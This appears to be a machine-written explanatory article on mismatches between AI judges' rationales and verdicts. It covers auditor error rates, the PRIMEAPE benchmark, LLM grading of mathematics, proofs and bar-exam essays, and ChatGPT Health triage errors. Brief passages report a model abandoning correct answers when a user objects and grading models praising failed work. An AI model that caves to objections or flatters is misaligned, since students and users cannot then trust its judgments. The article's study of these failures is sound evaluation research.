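The auditor is itself a language model, and its mistakes can have a large effect when mismatches are rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this. They apply it to the share of correct answers, but it works for any yes-or-no label. Let $\theta$ be the true mismatch rate. Let $q_1$ be the auditor's sensitivity, the share of real mismatches it flags, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of consistent outputs it passes. The expected share of outputs flagged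 is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Suppose that 3% of 10,000 outputs are real mismatches, and that the auditor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It will flag 270 of the 300 mismatches, along with 485 (5%) of the 9,700 consistent outputs. That makes 755 flags, or about 7.6% of all outputs, and only 36% of them are real mismatches. The flag rate is about two and a half times the true mismatch rate, even though the auditor classifies more than 90% of outputs correctly.

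The distortion depends on how common mismatches are:

| True mismatch rate | Outputs flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 3% | 7.6% | 36% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 89% |

This auditor overstates any true rate below one-third. The assumed error rates are not unusually bad. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. If the true rate were 3%, an auditor with that sensitivity and specificity would flag 5.7% of outputs, and 46% of its flags would be correct.

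If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Zhang and colleagues do not report the error rates of their auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, so nobody can correct their results this way without further work. The auditor failed 6.8% of judgments in one condition and 14.8% in another. If it had the error rates from the worked example, the true rates would be 2.1% and 11.5%. If it had those of the GPT-5.4 judge, they would be 4.3% and 13.8%. Neither correction would remove the vague and incomplete critiques, because the auditor is following its instructions when it flags them. Counting contradictions would require a separate label, like the one Jin and Chen used.

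Auditor error can also create differences between conditions. If the auditor's error rates are the same in both, the measured gap between conditions shrinks but keeps its direction. But the true/false and rating audits used different instructions, so their error rates may differ. Suppose the true mismatch rate is 3% for both formats and the auditor's sensitivity is 90%, but its specificity is 95% for true/false verdicts and 90% for ratings. The auditor would flag 7.6% of the true/false judgments and 12.4% of the ratings, so ratings would look less consistent only because the auditor wrongly flagged more of them.

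An auditor that misses most problems instead understates how common they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in conversations with transaction agents. As a rough illustration, the paper says that if such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the exact error rates. If the judge reports no defects, no formula can recover the true rate.

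When mismatches are rare, the auditor's false alarms matter most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about content moderation, and recommends concentrating human checks on cases without a violation. For critiques, this means having people check many judgments that are in fact consistent. (Another approach, which *PRIMEAPE* (2026) takes, is to infer the verdict from the rationale with an NLI model, but that model's errors need checking too.)

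Checking more judgments makes the estimated mismatch rate much more precise. Suppose people confirm that 100 judgments are consistent and find that the auditor flagged five of them. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. If the auditor flags 7.6% of all judgments and its sensitivity is 90%, the true mismatch rate could be anywhere from zero to 6.7%. With 1,000 consistent judgments and 50 false alarms, that range would narrow to 1.2% to 4.4%.

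## Recovering a judge's verdict from its rationale alone

An auditor who can see the verdict, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, may read a vague rationale as supporting it. *PRIMEAPE*, which presents a November 2026 benchmark for LLM judges, avoids this by hiding the verdict. A person or an NLI model infers a verdict from the rationale alone, and the researchers compare it with the judge's verdict.

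Each judge compares two answers to the same instruction on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, it decides whether A is better, B is better or the two tie. In one example, the instruction asks for the name of Chris Tucker's first film. Answer A gives *House Party 3*. Answer B gives *Friday*, then replaces it with *Panther*. The human annotator preferred A on truthfulness and overall quality and marked the other three criteria as ties.

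The benchmark has 2,205 such pairs, with 1,242 in English and between 86 and 200 each in French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. One person labeled each pair and wrote a reason for every label, and another reviewed the work.

The judges were twelve models from 2024 and 2025, and they always wrote rationales before verdicts. In joint calls, a judge wrote rationales for all five criteria and then listed all five verdicts. In separate calls, it gave a rationale and verdict for one criterion at a time.

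### The self-consistency score

To infer a verdict automatically, the researchers gave an NLI model the rationale and three hypotheses: that A is better, that B is better, and that the two are equally good. The hypothesis with the highest entailment probability became the inferred verdict, however low that probability was. A judge's self-consistency is how often the inferred verdict matches the real one, averaged equally over the three possible verdicts:

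$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\,\in\,\{A,\,B,\,\text{tie}\}} P(\text{inferred} = c \mid \text{judge's verdict} = c).$$

The equal weights matter because some verdicts are easier to recover than others. On the human annotators' English rationales, the NLI model recovered 93% of ties, 84% of preferences for A and only 71% of preferences for B. Suppose two judges never contradict themselves and write rationales as clear as these, but one returns a tie 90% of the time and the other 10%, with the rest of their verdicts split evenly between A and B. A simple match rate would give the first judge 91% and the second 79%, while the balanced score would give both 83%.

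The example also shows that a perfectly consistent judge would score below 100%. Human rationales averaged 82.7% across six languages, which is a better benchmark for the judges than 100%.

The researchers left Yoruba out of these averages because the NLI model recovered only 56% of the human labels in that language. For all 13 human rationales stating that B was best in every respect, the model chose A. Hugging Face's *Model card for mDeBERTa-v3-base-xnli-multilingual-nli-2mil7* lists the 27 languages in the model's NLI training, and Yoruba isn't one of them. Norwegian isn't either, but the model recovered 81% of the Norwegian labels, perhaps because the list includes Swedish, a close relative.

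These are the judges' self-consistency scores, in percent:

| Judge | Joint calls | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5 | 74.7 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 63.5 |
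| Phi-4-mini | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 53.9 |

The average was about 72% for both joint and separate calls. Joint calls put other text between a rationale and its verdict, which gives a judge more opportunity to mix up the criteria, but this did not lower the average. Separate calls produced rationales that were twice as long but no more consistent overall. GPT-5 was more consistent with separate calls, and Llama 3.1 8B was much less consistent.

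The judges' average ranged from 67% in Spanish to 73% in English, and in every language it was 10 to 17 points below the score for human rationales. Some of that gap may come from real mismatches between rationale and verdict, and some from the NLI model having more trouble with the judges' writing than with people's.

### What people found beside wrong verdicts

A verdict counts as wrong here if it differs from the human label. This is a loose standard, because each label is one person's judgment and some disagreements are matters of taste. For example, two answers list selling points for online survey software. The annotator preferred A because it was richer and more detailed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred B because it focused on features that set one product apart from its competitors. Both reasons are sensible, but Gemini's verdict counts as wrong.

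Self-consistency, as measured by the NLI model, was 76% to 77% when the verdict was right and 66% when it was wrong. This looks like evidence that judges' reasons often fail to support their wrong verdicts. To check, the researchers asked people to infer the verdict from each of 390 rationales, 130 each in English, Norwegian and Urdu. The readers did not see the verdict, the instruction or the answers, and could reply "A", "B", "tie" or "can't tell".

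About half of the 390 rationales accompanied wrong verdicts. The percentages in the paper imply these counts for the 194 that did:

| Verdict inferred from the rationale | People | NLI model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own wrong verdict | 168 (87%) | 136 (70%) |
| The human label | 4 (2%) | 28 (14%) |
| Neither | 22 (11%) | 30 (15%) |

Most of the human "neither" readings were "can't tell". People recovered the judge's verdict about as often when it was right (85%) as when it was wrong (87%), so the difference in the NLI model's results did not appear in theirs. Chan and colleagues hold that a good consistency metric should not depend on whether the model's prediction is right, and they test this by using the predicted label itself as the rationale. *PRIMEAPE* does not run this test, but the human readings suggest that its NLI score would have trouble meeting the standard.

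The human readings are fairly reliable. Two people read 135 of the rationales independently and agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.88 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). Of their 11 disagreements, 8 involved "can't tell". They also read 75 human rationales as a control and recovered the right label from 99%. But the readers were the paper's authors, and only one person read most of the rationales.

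Only 2% of the 194 rationales given with wrong verdicts supported the human label. If they were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 5%, which is narrow enough to conclude that such rationales are uncommon. Each judge contributed only 24 to 39 rationales, too few to compare judges, and the sample covers only three languages. People recovered the wrong verdict from 92% of the English rationales, 85% of the Norwegian and 83% of the Urdu, and some of their notes mention ungrammatical text in Norwegian and Urdu.

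One instruction could hide contradictions: if a rationale stated a conclusion, the readers had to record it even if the reasons favored the other answer. A rationale that praised A throughout and ended with "Final verdict: B" would count as B. But the readers also had a box to tick in such cases, and they ticked it for only 1.8% of the judges' rationales, or about 7 of the 390. Clear contradictions between the reasons and the stated conclusion therefore seem to have been rare.

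### How a misreading becomes a contradiction

A study that relied on the NLI model would have found that 58 of the 194 rationales (30%) did not match their wrong verdicts, and that 28 of these appeared to support the human label. People found only 4 such rationales, so they must have read at least 24 of the 28 differently.

Across all 390 rationales, the NLI model and the human readers disagreed on 109:

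- In 40, the model inferred a tie where people saw a preference for A or B.
- In 30, it reversed A and B.
- In 30, people answered "can't tell", which the model could not do.
- In the other 9, it inferred a preference where people saw a tie.

The false ties may explain why the NLI model did worse on wrong verdicts. Judges return ties much less often than people do, so many of their wrong verdicts express a slight preference where the annotator saw none. A rationale such as "both answers are fine, but B is a little clearer" supports B. If the NLI model classifies it as a tie, the rationale will appear to match the human label and contradict the verdict. The paper does not report how many of the 28 apparent cases arose this way.

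The NLI model makes these errors more often when its confidence is low. Its readings matched people's 84% of the time when its highest entailment probability was at least 0.5, compared with 61% when the probability was lower. But the probability reached 0.5 on only 44% of the judges' rationales, so most of the model's readings across the benchmark fall in the less reliable group. Agreement with people also varied by judge, from 54% for Qwen3-32B's rationales to 95% for Gemini's. These figures rest on few rationales, but they suggest that Gemini's high self-consistency may be partly due to its rationales being easier for an NLI model to interpret.

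The "can't tell" cases need a different remedy, because the NLI model has to pick a verdict even when the rationale doesn't indicate which answer is better. An example is "A is more detailed and B is more concise." Jin and Chen let their evaluator answer "unclear" in such cases.

Some rationales are clear only to a reader who knows the question. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) trained models to answer commonsense questions from human-written rationales. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The rationale given is only that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. On one version of the dataset, a model given the rationale and the answer options chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 81% for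 a model that also had the question. Missing context seems to matter less in *PRIMEAPE*, since people recovered nearly all the labels in the control group without it.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, propose a way to distinguish a tie from missing evidence. For each criterion $k$, the verified claims in a rationale give a range of possible values for the comparison $d_k$, from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). An explicit tie gives exactly 0. If $\omega_k$ is the weight of each criterion and $v$ is 1 for a verdict of A and −1 for B, the support for the verdict is the lowest value that

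$$v\sum_k \omega_k d_k$$

can take within those ranges. If even the lowest value is positive, the rationale is enough to establish the verdict.

Suppose that accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and that a rationale for choosing A establishes an advantage of at least 0.5 on accuracy. If it also says that the two answers are equally clear, the support is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If it never mentions clarity, B could be much clearer, and the support falls to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. The second rationale is incomplete, but it doesn't contradict the verdict. (The method relies on models to extract and verify the claims, including an NLI model, so misreadings can still affect it.)

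### Whether the rationale has the right answer

People reading the rationales for judges' wrong verdicts recovered the human label in 4 of 194 cases. In most of the others, the rationale supported the wrong verdict. This suggests that judges' mistakes don't usually come from reaching the right answer in the rationale and then failing to report it, even though a contradiction beside a wrong verdict can give that impression.

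A further test in *PRIMEAPE* supports this, though less directly. Judges often state their preference in the rationale, so *PRIMEAPE* deleted every sentence containing a word such as "better", "equally" or "tie" and ran the NLI model again. (The masked-label test in *READER* deletes only the label words.) When the judge's verdict was wrong, the remaining text still matched that verdict 59% of the time and the human label 23%.

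Even the 23% probably includes cases the NLI model misclassified. In the survey software example, the deletion removed Gemini's statement that B was better and left only a criticism of A. A person would still infer B, but the NLI model gave all three hypotheses a probability near zero and selected A. Because A was also the human label, Gemini's reasons appeared to support the human's choice.

Other work on judges that compare two answers also finds that their mistakes lie in the reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with human ones and counted a critique as flawed if the two differed too much. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so judges rarely appeared to reason well and then choose the wrong answer. But 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's also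 came with flawed critiques. These rates may be too high, because a critique can differ from a human's and still be sound.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a fact-checking example in which DeepSeek-R1's wrong verdict followed from its faulty reasons. The human critic faulted one answer for unsupported speculation and irrelevant discussion, while DeepSeek-R1 praised the speculation and defended the discussion.

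Correcting judges by replacing their verdicts with whatever their rationales seem to support would be a mistake. In the *PRIMEAPE* sample, using the NLI model this way would fix 28 wrong verdicts but make about 41 of the 196 correct ones wrong. The net loss would be larger in ordinary use if the judge were right more than half the time.

The judges in these results only had to choose A, B or a tie, and nobody disputed their answers. Mismatches may be more common when the verdict is easier to confuse, as in the thermostat scenario Ekekezie describes, or when a user disputes it, as in the repeated challenges to Qwen3-32B's correct answers.

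## Grading of student work

Most of the mismatches that researchers have described in grading are differences of degree. The comment and the mark may both be favourable or both unfavourable, but the comment fits a mark several points higher or lower. A mark out of 14 leaves much more room for such differences than a choice between A, B and a tie. Unlike the rubric judges that train other models, these graders write for students, who may read the comment and the mark side by side.

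A mark can be wrong even when the rationale agrees with it. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's and Llama's explanations were consistent with the essay scores the models gave, although ChatGPT scored more strictly than human raters.

### Errors that cost too little

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' marks with experts' on 224 answers from high-school mathematics exams. The models' input also included the scoring rubric, which gives a running total of points beside steps of a reference solution. For example, "3 points" beside a step means that a student whose work is correct up to that point has earned three points in total.

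One problem asked students to simplify a trigonometric function, find its value at 0, its period and the intervals where it increases, and prove an inequality. A student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro found the same mistake, labeled it a "Major Error", and gave 11.

In its comment, Gemini explained that it gave full credit for the value at 0 and the period, and partial credit for later steps as "Error Carried Forward", a convention that awards points for sound work based on an earlier wrong result. It also noted that the student's function happened to have the same minimum as the correct one on the relevant interval. The expert, applying the rubric, gave no credit for the proof because it was about the wrong function.

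Another problem required finding when a sequence is geometric and then computing a related sum. The student checked only the first three terms and left a term out of the sum. The first two terms of the student's series add up to 8, but the student's formula gives 3. Gemini noticed both errors and deducted one of the seven points for the first part and three of the seven for the second.

These are the four cases that Mao and colleagues print, all marked out of 14:

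| Problem | Expert | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini's view of the main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric function | 2 | 11 | A major error, but later steps earn credit |
| Sequence, first student | 5 | 10 | No general proof, and a mistake in the sum |
| Triangle | 9 | 14 | Some algebra is missing, but the student implied it |
| Sequence, second student | 1 | 7 | The first part is a valid alternative method |

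In the last case, the comment and the mark agree, but both are too generous because Gemini treated the student's partial derivation as a complete solution.

Mao and colleagues conclude from the first two cases that the failure lies more in scoring policy than in detecting errors. If so, Gemini's comment and mark barely conflict in the trigonometry case, since a teacher who accepts error carried forward could make the same comment and still give a high mark. The mark conflicts mainly with the rubric. The first sequence case is closer to a real mismatch between comment and mark, because nothing in the excerpt explains why a solution with a missing proof should lose only one point out of seven.

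It is less clear how many cases beyond these two fit this reading. Gemini's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 64 answers (29%), whereas a second expert who re-marked 50 answers never differed by that much. Mao and colleagues attribute 26 of the 64 differences to the severity of an error, 20 to logical rigor, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation, but they don't report how many of the 64 comments named the key error. The logical-rigor category includes gaps that the judge missed as well as gaps that it identified but did not penalize, as in the first sequence case.

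The other experiments give mixed evidence on whether Gemini's scoring policy was the main problem. Telling Gemini to verify each step before scoring raised the share of large misses from 29% to 35%, which suggests that a lack of checking was not the problem. However, showing it two graded answers to the same problem lowered the share only to 26%, and those examples should have helped more if the scoring policy was mainly at fault. Gemini also made large misses on only 13% of solutions written by language models, which the experts had marked by the same process. A bad scoring policy should have affected Gemini's marks on those solutions too, unless the models made kinds of mistakes that Gemini marks more strictly.

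### Errors that cost too much

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found the opposite tendency in an undergraduate course that required written proofs. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded the same 30 submissions to a five-part problem by choosing items from a rubric.

The two assistants chose the same item for the quality of the solution 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time and with the undergraduate 63%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the model agreed with each of them 33% of the time.

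In these disagreements, the model had often found a real mistake and then chosen a lower rubric item than the assistant did. Mahinpei and colleagues don't say how often. They suggest the line between a major and a minor error is partly subjective. In a sample rubric from the course, a fully correct solution earns 8 points, one with minor but nontrivial logical issues earns 6.5, and one that makes significant progress without solving the problem earns 5. Two graders could describe the same gap in a solution in the same words and still differ by 1.5 points.

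The model also marked students down for skipping steps that were optional under the course's conventions. Sometimes it penalized a proof for using a different approach from the instructor's, even though the prompt stated twice that a solution didn't have to match.

The two studies used different models, prompts and rubrics, so they don't show whether models are generally too lenient or too harsh. In both, though, a model could identify an error correctly and still give it the wrong weight in the grade.

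The way the proof-course system assembled its output could also create mismatches. Two copies of o3-mini each chose a grade and then wrote feedback "based on the grade you gave". A third copy picked the better grade and the better feedback separately, so a student could receive one copy's grade with feedback the other had written for a different grade. Mahinpei and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

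### What the rubric allows

A comment may seem not to fit its mark only because the reader doesn't know the rubric. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models mark 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The official regulation sorts answers into eight tiers. Five of them apply when the final answer is correct:

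| Tier | Reasoning | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unusable | 0–1 |
| 5 | Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| 6 | Acceptable | 5–6 |
| 7 | Good | 7–8 |
| 8 | Very good | 9–10 |

One question was about two former directors who ordered refrigerators in their old company's name. A candidate correctly concluded that the seller could demand payment from the company, but didn't cite Section 1023/1, the good-faith rule that decides the matter. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the conclusions were correct and the section was missing, placed the answer in tier 6, and gave it 5.5 points. Tier 6 is worth 5 to 6 points, so the mark fits the comment, though it might look harsh for an answer with the right conclusions and one missing citation.

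The choice of tier 6 is harder to settle. One examiner considered the missing section decisive and gave the answer 1 point, while the other two gave it 7 and 8. The regulation doesn't specify how many points to deduct for such an omission, so all three marks are compatible with the same description of the answer. An auditor who called 5.5 too lenient or too harsh would be siding with some qualified examiners over others.

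GPT-5.4 Pro commented that one answer didn't cite Section 1023/1 and gave it 5.5, in tier 6. It commented that another answer didn't make the same rule explicit, but gave that one 7, in tier 7. The second answer may have been better in other ways, but the two short comments don't explain the difference. Part of the difference could be chance, since GPT-5.4 Pro's marks varied somewhat when the researchers repeated the grading with the same inputs.

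GPT-5.4 Mini produced a clearer mismatch. It consistently wrote that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then put the answer in tier 7, which requires good reasoning. This is the closest any of these grading studies comes to a contradiction, because the comment and the tier imply opposite judgments of the reasoning. The numerical mark by itself is too high but doesn't contradict the comment. A correct answer with incomplete reasoning might deserve up to 6 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini gave 7.5 or 8 to the three answers that most divided the examiners.

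Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses but gave each of the 15 answers a mark of either 3.5 or 7.5. When its analysis described a middling answer, neither mark matched. Telling the model to reason more carefully would probably not fix this, because the problem was how it used the scale.

### Praise beside poor marks

The tone of a comment can also be too kind for the work. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, analyzed 3,041 answers to open-ended computer science questions at a Spanish university. Each answer had a mark from 0 to 10 and a comment from a human instructor, and the same from each of three models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For answers that the instructors graded 0 to 2, the comments differed considerably:

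| | Instructors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Comments that identify a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Comments that suggest an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |
| Average tone, from −1 to +1 | −0.07 | +0.17 to +0.26 |

The instructors' tone rose with the grade, to an average of +0.45 for answers they graded 8 to 10. The models' tone was positive throughout and changed much less.

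Zhao and colleagues measured praise and tone crudely. They detected praise with patterns such as "correctly", which would also count "you did not correctly explain". Unless the pattern matched whole words, it would count "incorrectly" too, much as Aamir and Bin Adil's parser found CORRECT inside INCORRECT. Zhao and colleagues checked a sample by hand but give no error rate. They measured tone with VADER, which relies on a list of positive and negative words, so advice to "improve" an answer may have made a comment look more positive.

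A more basic limit is that the analysis grouped the comments by the instructor's grade, not the model's. Suppose an instructor gives an answer 2 and Qwen gives it 5, with the comment "You correctly define a container but don't explain how to build one." The analysis counts this comment as praise for a very poor answer, though it is reasonable given Qwen's own grade. Qwen's grades averaged 1.28 points above the instructors', so such cases may be common. Gemini's average was almost the same as the instructors', but it too may have graded many of these answers higher, since a grade of 0 to 2 leaves little room to go lower.

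The figures are therefore not a contradiction rate. Researchers could calculate one from the study's public dataset, which lists each model's total score beside its comment. They would first regroup the comments by the model's own score. Readers who couldn't see that score would then estimate a mark from each comment, or answer "can't tell", much as the readers in *PRIMEAPE* inferred hidden verdicts. If the model gave a 2, an estimate of 4 would be a difference of degree, while an estimate of 9 would indicate a contradiction. A comment that listed only strengths without judging the answer as a whole would be one-sided. The instructors' comments could serve as a control, because readers can't always guess the mark even from a comment that matches it well.

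### The same rationales against two sets of labels

*A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* shows that changing the labels used for comparison can make a large difference. The model processes audio of a Mandarin speaker reading an English sentence. It labels the sentence's accuracy, fluency and prosody (rhythm and intonation), then labels each word and sound, and finally writes a rationale. The researchers converted the sentence's accuracy label to negative, neutral or positive and used a second model to classify the rationale's tone.

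They did this for 1,941 outputs, once with the speech model's own labels and once with labels from human raters. Each row below gives the percentages of rationales with each tone for one accuracy label:

| Label from | Accuracy label | Negative rationale | Neutral rationale | Positive rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Negative | 88.1 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| The model | Neutral | 10.8 | 89.2 | 0.0 |
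| The model | Positive | 0.0 | 8.9 | 91.1 |
| Human raters | Negative | 44.5 | 47.4 | 8.0 |
| Human raters | Neutral | 26.3 | 52.6 | 21.1 |
| Human raters | Positive | 2.1 | 18.0 | 79.9 |

When the human label was negative, 55% of the rationales were milder than the label, and 8% were positive. When the model's own label was negative, only 12% were milder, and none were positive. Much of the apparent mildness therefore came from the model's labels, which the rationales followed. The same could be true of the computer science comments.

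The paper describes most of the mismatches with the model's own labels as one-step softenings, but the table doesn't quite support this. A neutral rationale beside a negative label is a softening, but a negative rationale beside a neutral label, or a neutral one beside a positive label, is harsher than the label. The paper doesn't give the number of outputs in each row of the table, but softenings could be the majority only if at least 43% of the model's labels were negative. That seems unlikely, because more than 80% of the labels in its training data were "Good" or "Excellent". The table does confirm that there were almost no reversals.

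This agreement weakened when the rationales went into detail. The researchers compared the rationales' descriptions of particular features with the labels the model had given those features. The correlation was 0.84 to 0.87 for accuracy, fluency and prosody, but only 0.50 for individual words and 0.20 for individual sounds. In one rationale, the model reported a slight error in the second *letter* of "troops", which suggests it was working partly from the spelling. A learner could get a suitable overall comment and still practice the wrong sound.

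### What a student can do

When a comment and a mark don't match, the student should first check the error that the comment describes. In the trigonometry and proof-course examples, the model had found a real error but misjudged how much it should lower the mark, so the comment was a better guide to what needed fixing than the mark. Other teaching assistants from the proof course also found the model's comments useful for work with major errors, but too long for work that was mostly correct.

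Many such errors are easy to check. At *x* = π/4, for example, 2 sin *x* cos *x* is 1 and 2 sin 2*x* is 2, so the student's substitution must be wrong. A real error needs correcting whether the mark was 2 or 11.

The student can then find the rubric item that the comment supports and ask the teacher about it. "Do later steps earn credit after a mistake in the second line?" is easier to answer than "Why did I get 11?" A specific question also helps show whether the disagreement is about the work or the rules. If the rubric doesn't cover an omission, as in the Thai exam, the teacher has to decide how many points to deduct for it.

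Asking the model to reconsider a mark is a poor way to check it. In Li and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B sometimes gave up a correct answer after a user objected without offering new evidence. A changed mark may likewise reflect the objection rather than a better reading of the work.

A comment can praise work that failed or leave out a misunderstanding, so students should be careful about what they infer from it. The computer science models identified misconceptions in far fewer poor answers than the instructors did.

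A mark that is too high can also do harm, because a student who gets 10 for work worth 5 may stop revising. Few students are likely to complain about such a mark. *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025) reports that most students rated a model's feedback on their written arguments "mostly useful" and "mostly accurate", whether or not they had answered the underlying question correctly. Teachers who want to find marks that are too high will have to check some work whose marks nobody disputes.

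## Medical triage with warning signs beside non-urgent advice

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care. A model can identify a dangerous condition and still tell the patient to wait, much as Gemini 3 Pro found a major error in a student's mathematics and still gave the answer 11 points out of 14. In early 2026, doctors at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, reported this problem in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, which had launched in January.

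### The test of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results, vital signs and examination findings. They gave ChatGPT Health each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. This produced 960 responses.

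The prompt asked for an explanation of up to 150 words, then one letter, then a confidence percentage. The letters were:

- A: home monitoring is enough
- B: a doctor's visit in the coming weeks
- C: a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours
- D: the emergency room, immediately

The explanation came before the letter, but the study's log lists the underlying model as a "thinking" version of GPT-5-mini, which may have chosen a letter before writing either.

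Three physicians decided which letter was right for each vignette. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighboring letters. Among the rest, only four vignettes required a D: two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health chose C for these patients instead of D:

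| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In total, the service under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. These responses covered two conditions, and 28 of the 33 failures involved asthma. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses to these cases.

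Some news reports misstated these details. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot didn't tell patients with ketoacidosis to go to the hospital, but 27 of 32 responses did. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reported that the chatbot suggested staying home or booking a routine appointment in some cases that needed immediate hospital care. All 33 failures were Cs, so none of them suggested either.

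### Reasons for waiting

In Mount Sinai's press release about the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy described an asthma scenario in which the explanation mentioned "early warning signs of respiratory failure", yet the advice was to wait. That explanation seems to contradict its verdict, but most of the explanations the researchers published do not.

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with test results, the patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can blow air out, is 320 liters per minute, compared with a personal best of 520. The patient's oxygen is low, and the carbon dioxide in their blood is slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they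 can no longer move enough air. The researchers consider these findings a sign of impending respiratory failure.

The study's supplement includes excerpts from five asthma responses that gave the answer C. All five mention that the patient can speak in full sentences and isn't using the extra muscles people use when they struggle to breathe. Two conclude that the patient is not in obvious respiratory failure, and two that the attack doesn't appear immediately life-threatening. The fifth describes these signs as reassuring but mentions that the attack has persisted. Someone who read these excerpts without the answer letters would probably guess C for most.

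None of the five mentions carbon dioxide. The best support for Ramaswamy's statement is in the journal's peer review file, where Ramaswamy and colleagues quote an explanation that does. It called the raised level "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", then added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The press statement is correct that the explanation identified a warning sign and that the advice was to wait, but it omits the reason the explanation gave for discounting the sign. The researchers themselves say that the model rationalized the sign away. The reason was poor, but the letter the model chose followed from it.

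The explanations in the diabetes case are closer to a mismatch with the verdict. The patient, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes, has great thirst and mild nausea, and the test results meet the diagnostic criteria for ketoacidosis. The supplement includes excerpts from all five ketoacidosis responses in the study that wrongly chose C. Four of the five name ketoacidosis, and one gives it as the most likely diagnosis.

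Here is how four of the ten excerpts compare with their letter, which was C each time:

| Patient | What the explanation contains | Relation to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, white woman, no added statements | The attack doesn't appear immediately life-threatening, but the patient should "be evaluated promptly" | Supports it |
| Asthma, white man, barrier to care | The patient is not in obvious respiratory failure, but "this is unstable and needs prompt treatment" | Difference of degree |
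| Diabetes, Black man, symptoms played down | The vital signs are reassuring, but the patient could get worse and should see someone "soon" | Supports it |
| Diabetes, white woman, barrier to care | The results best fit "early or mild" ketoacidosis, but the patient is not in obvious severe distress | Difference of degree |

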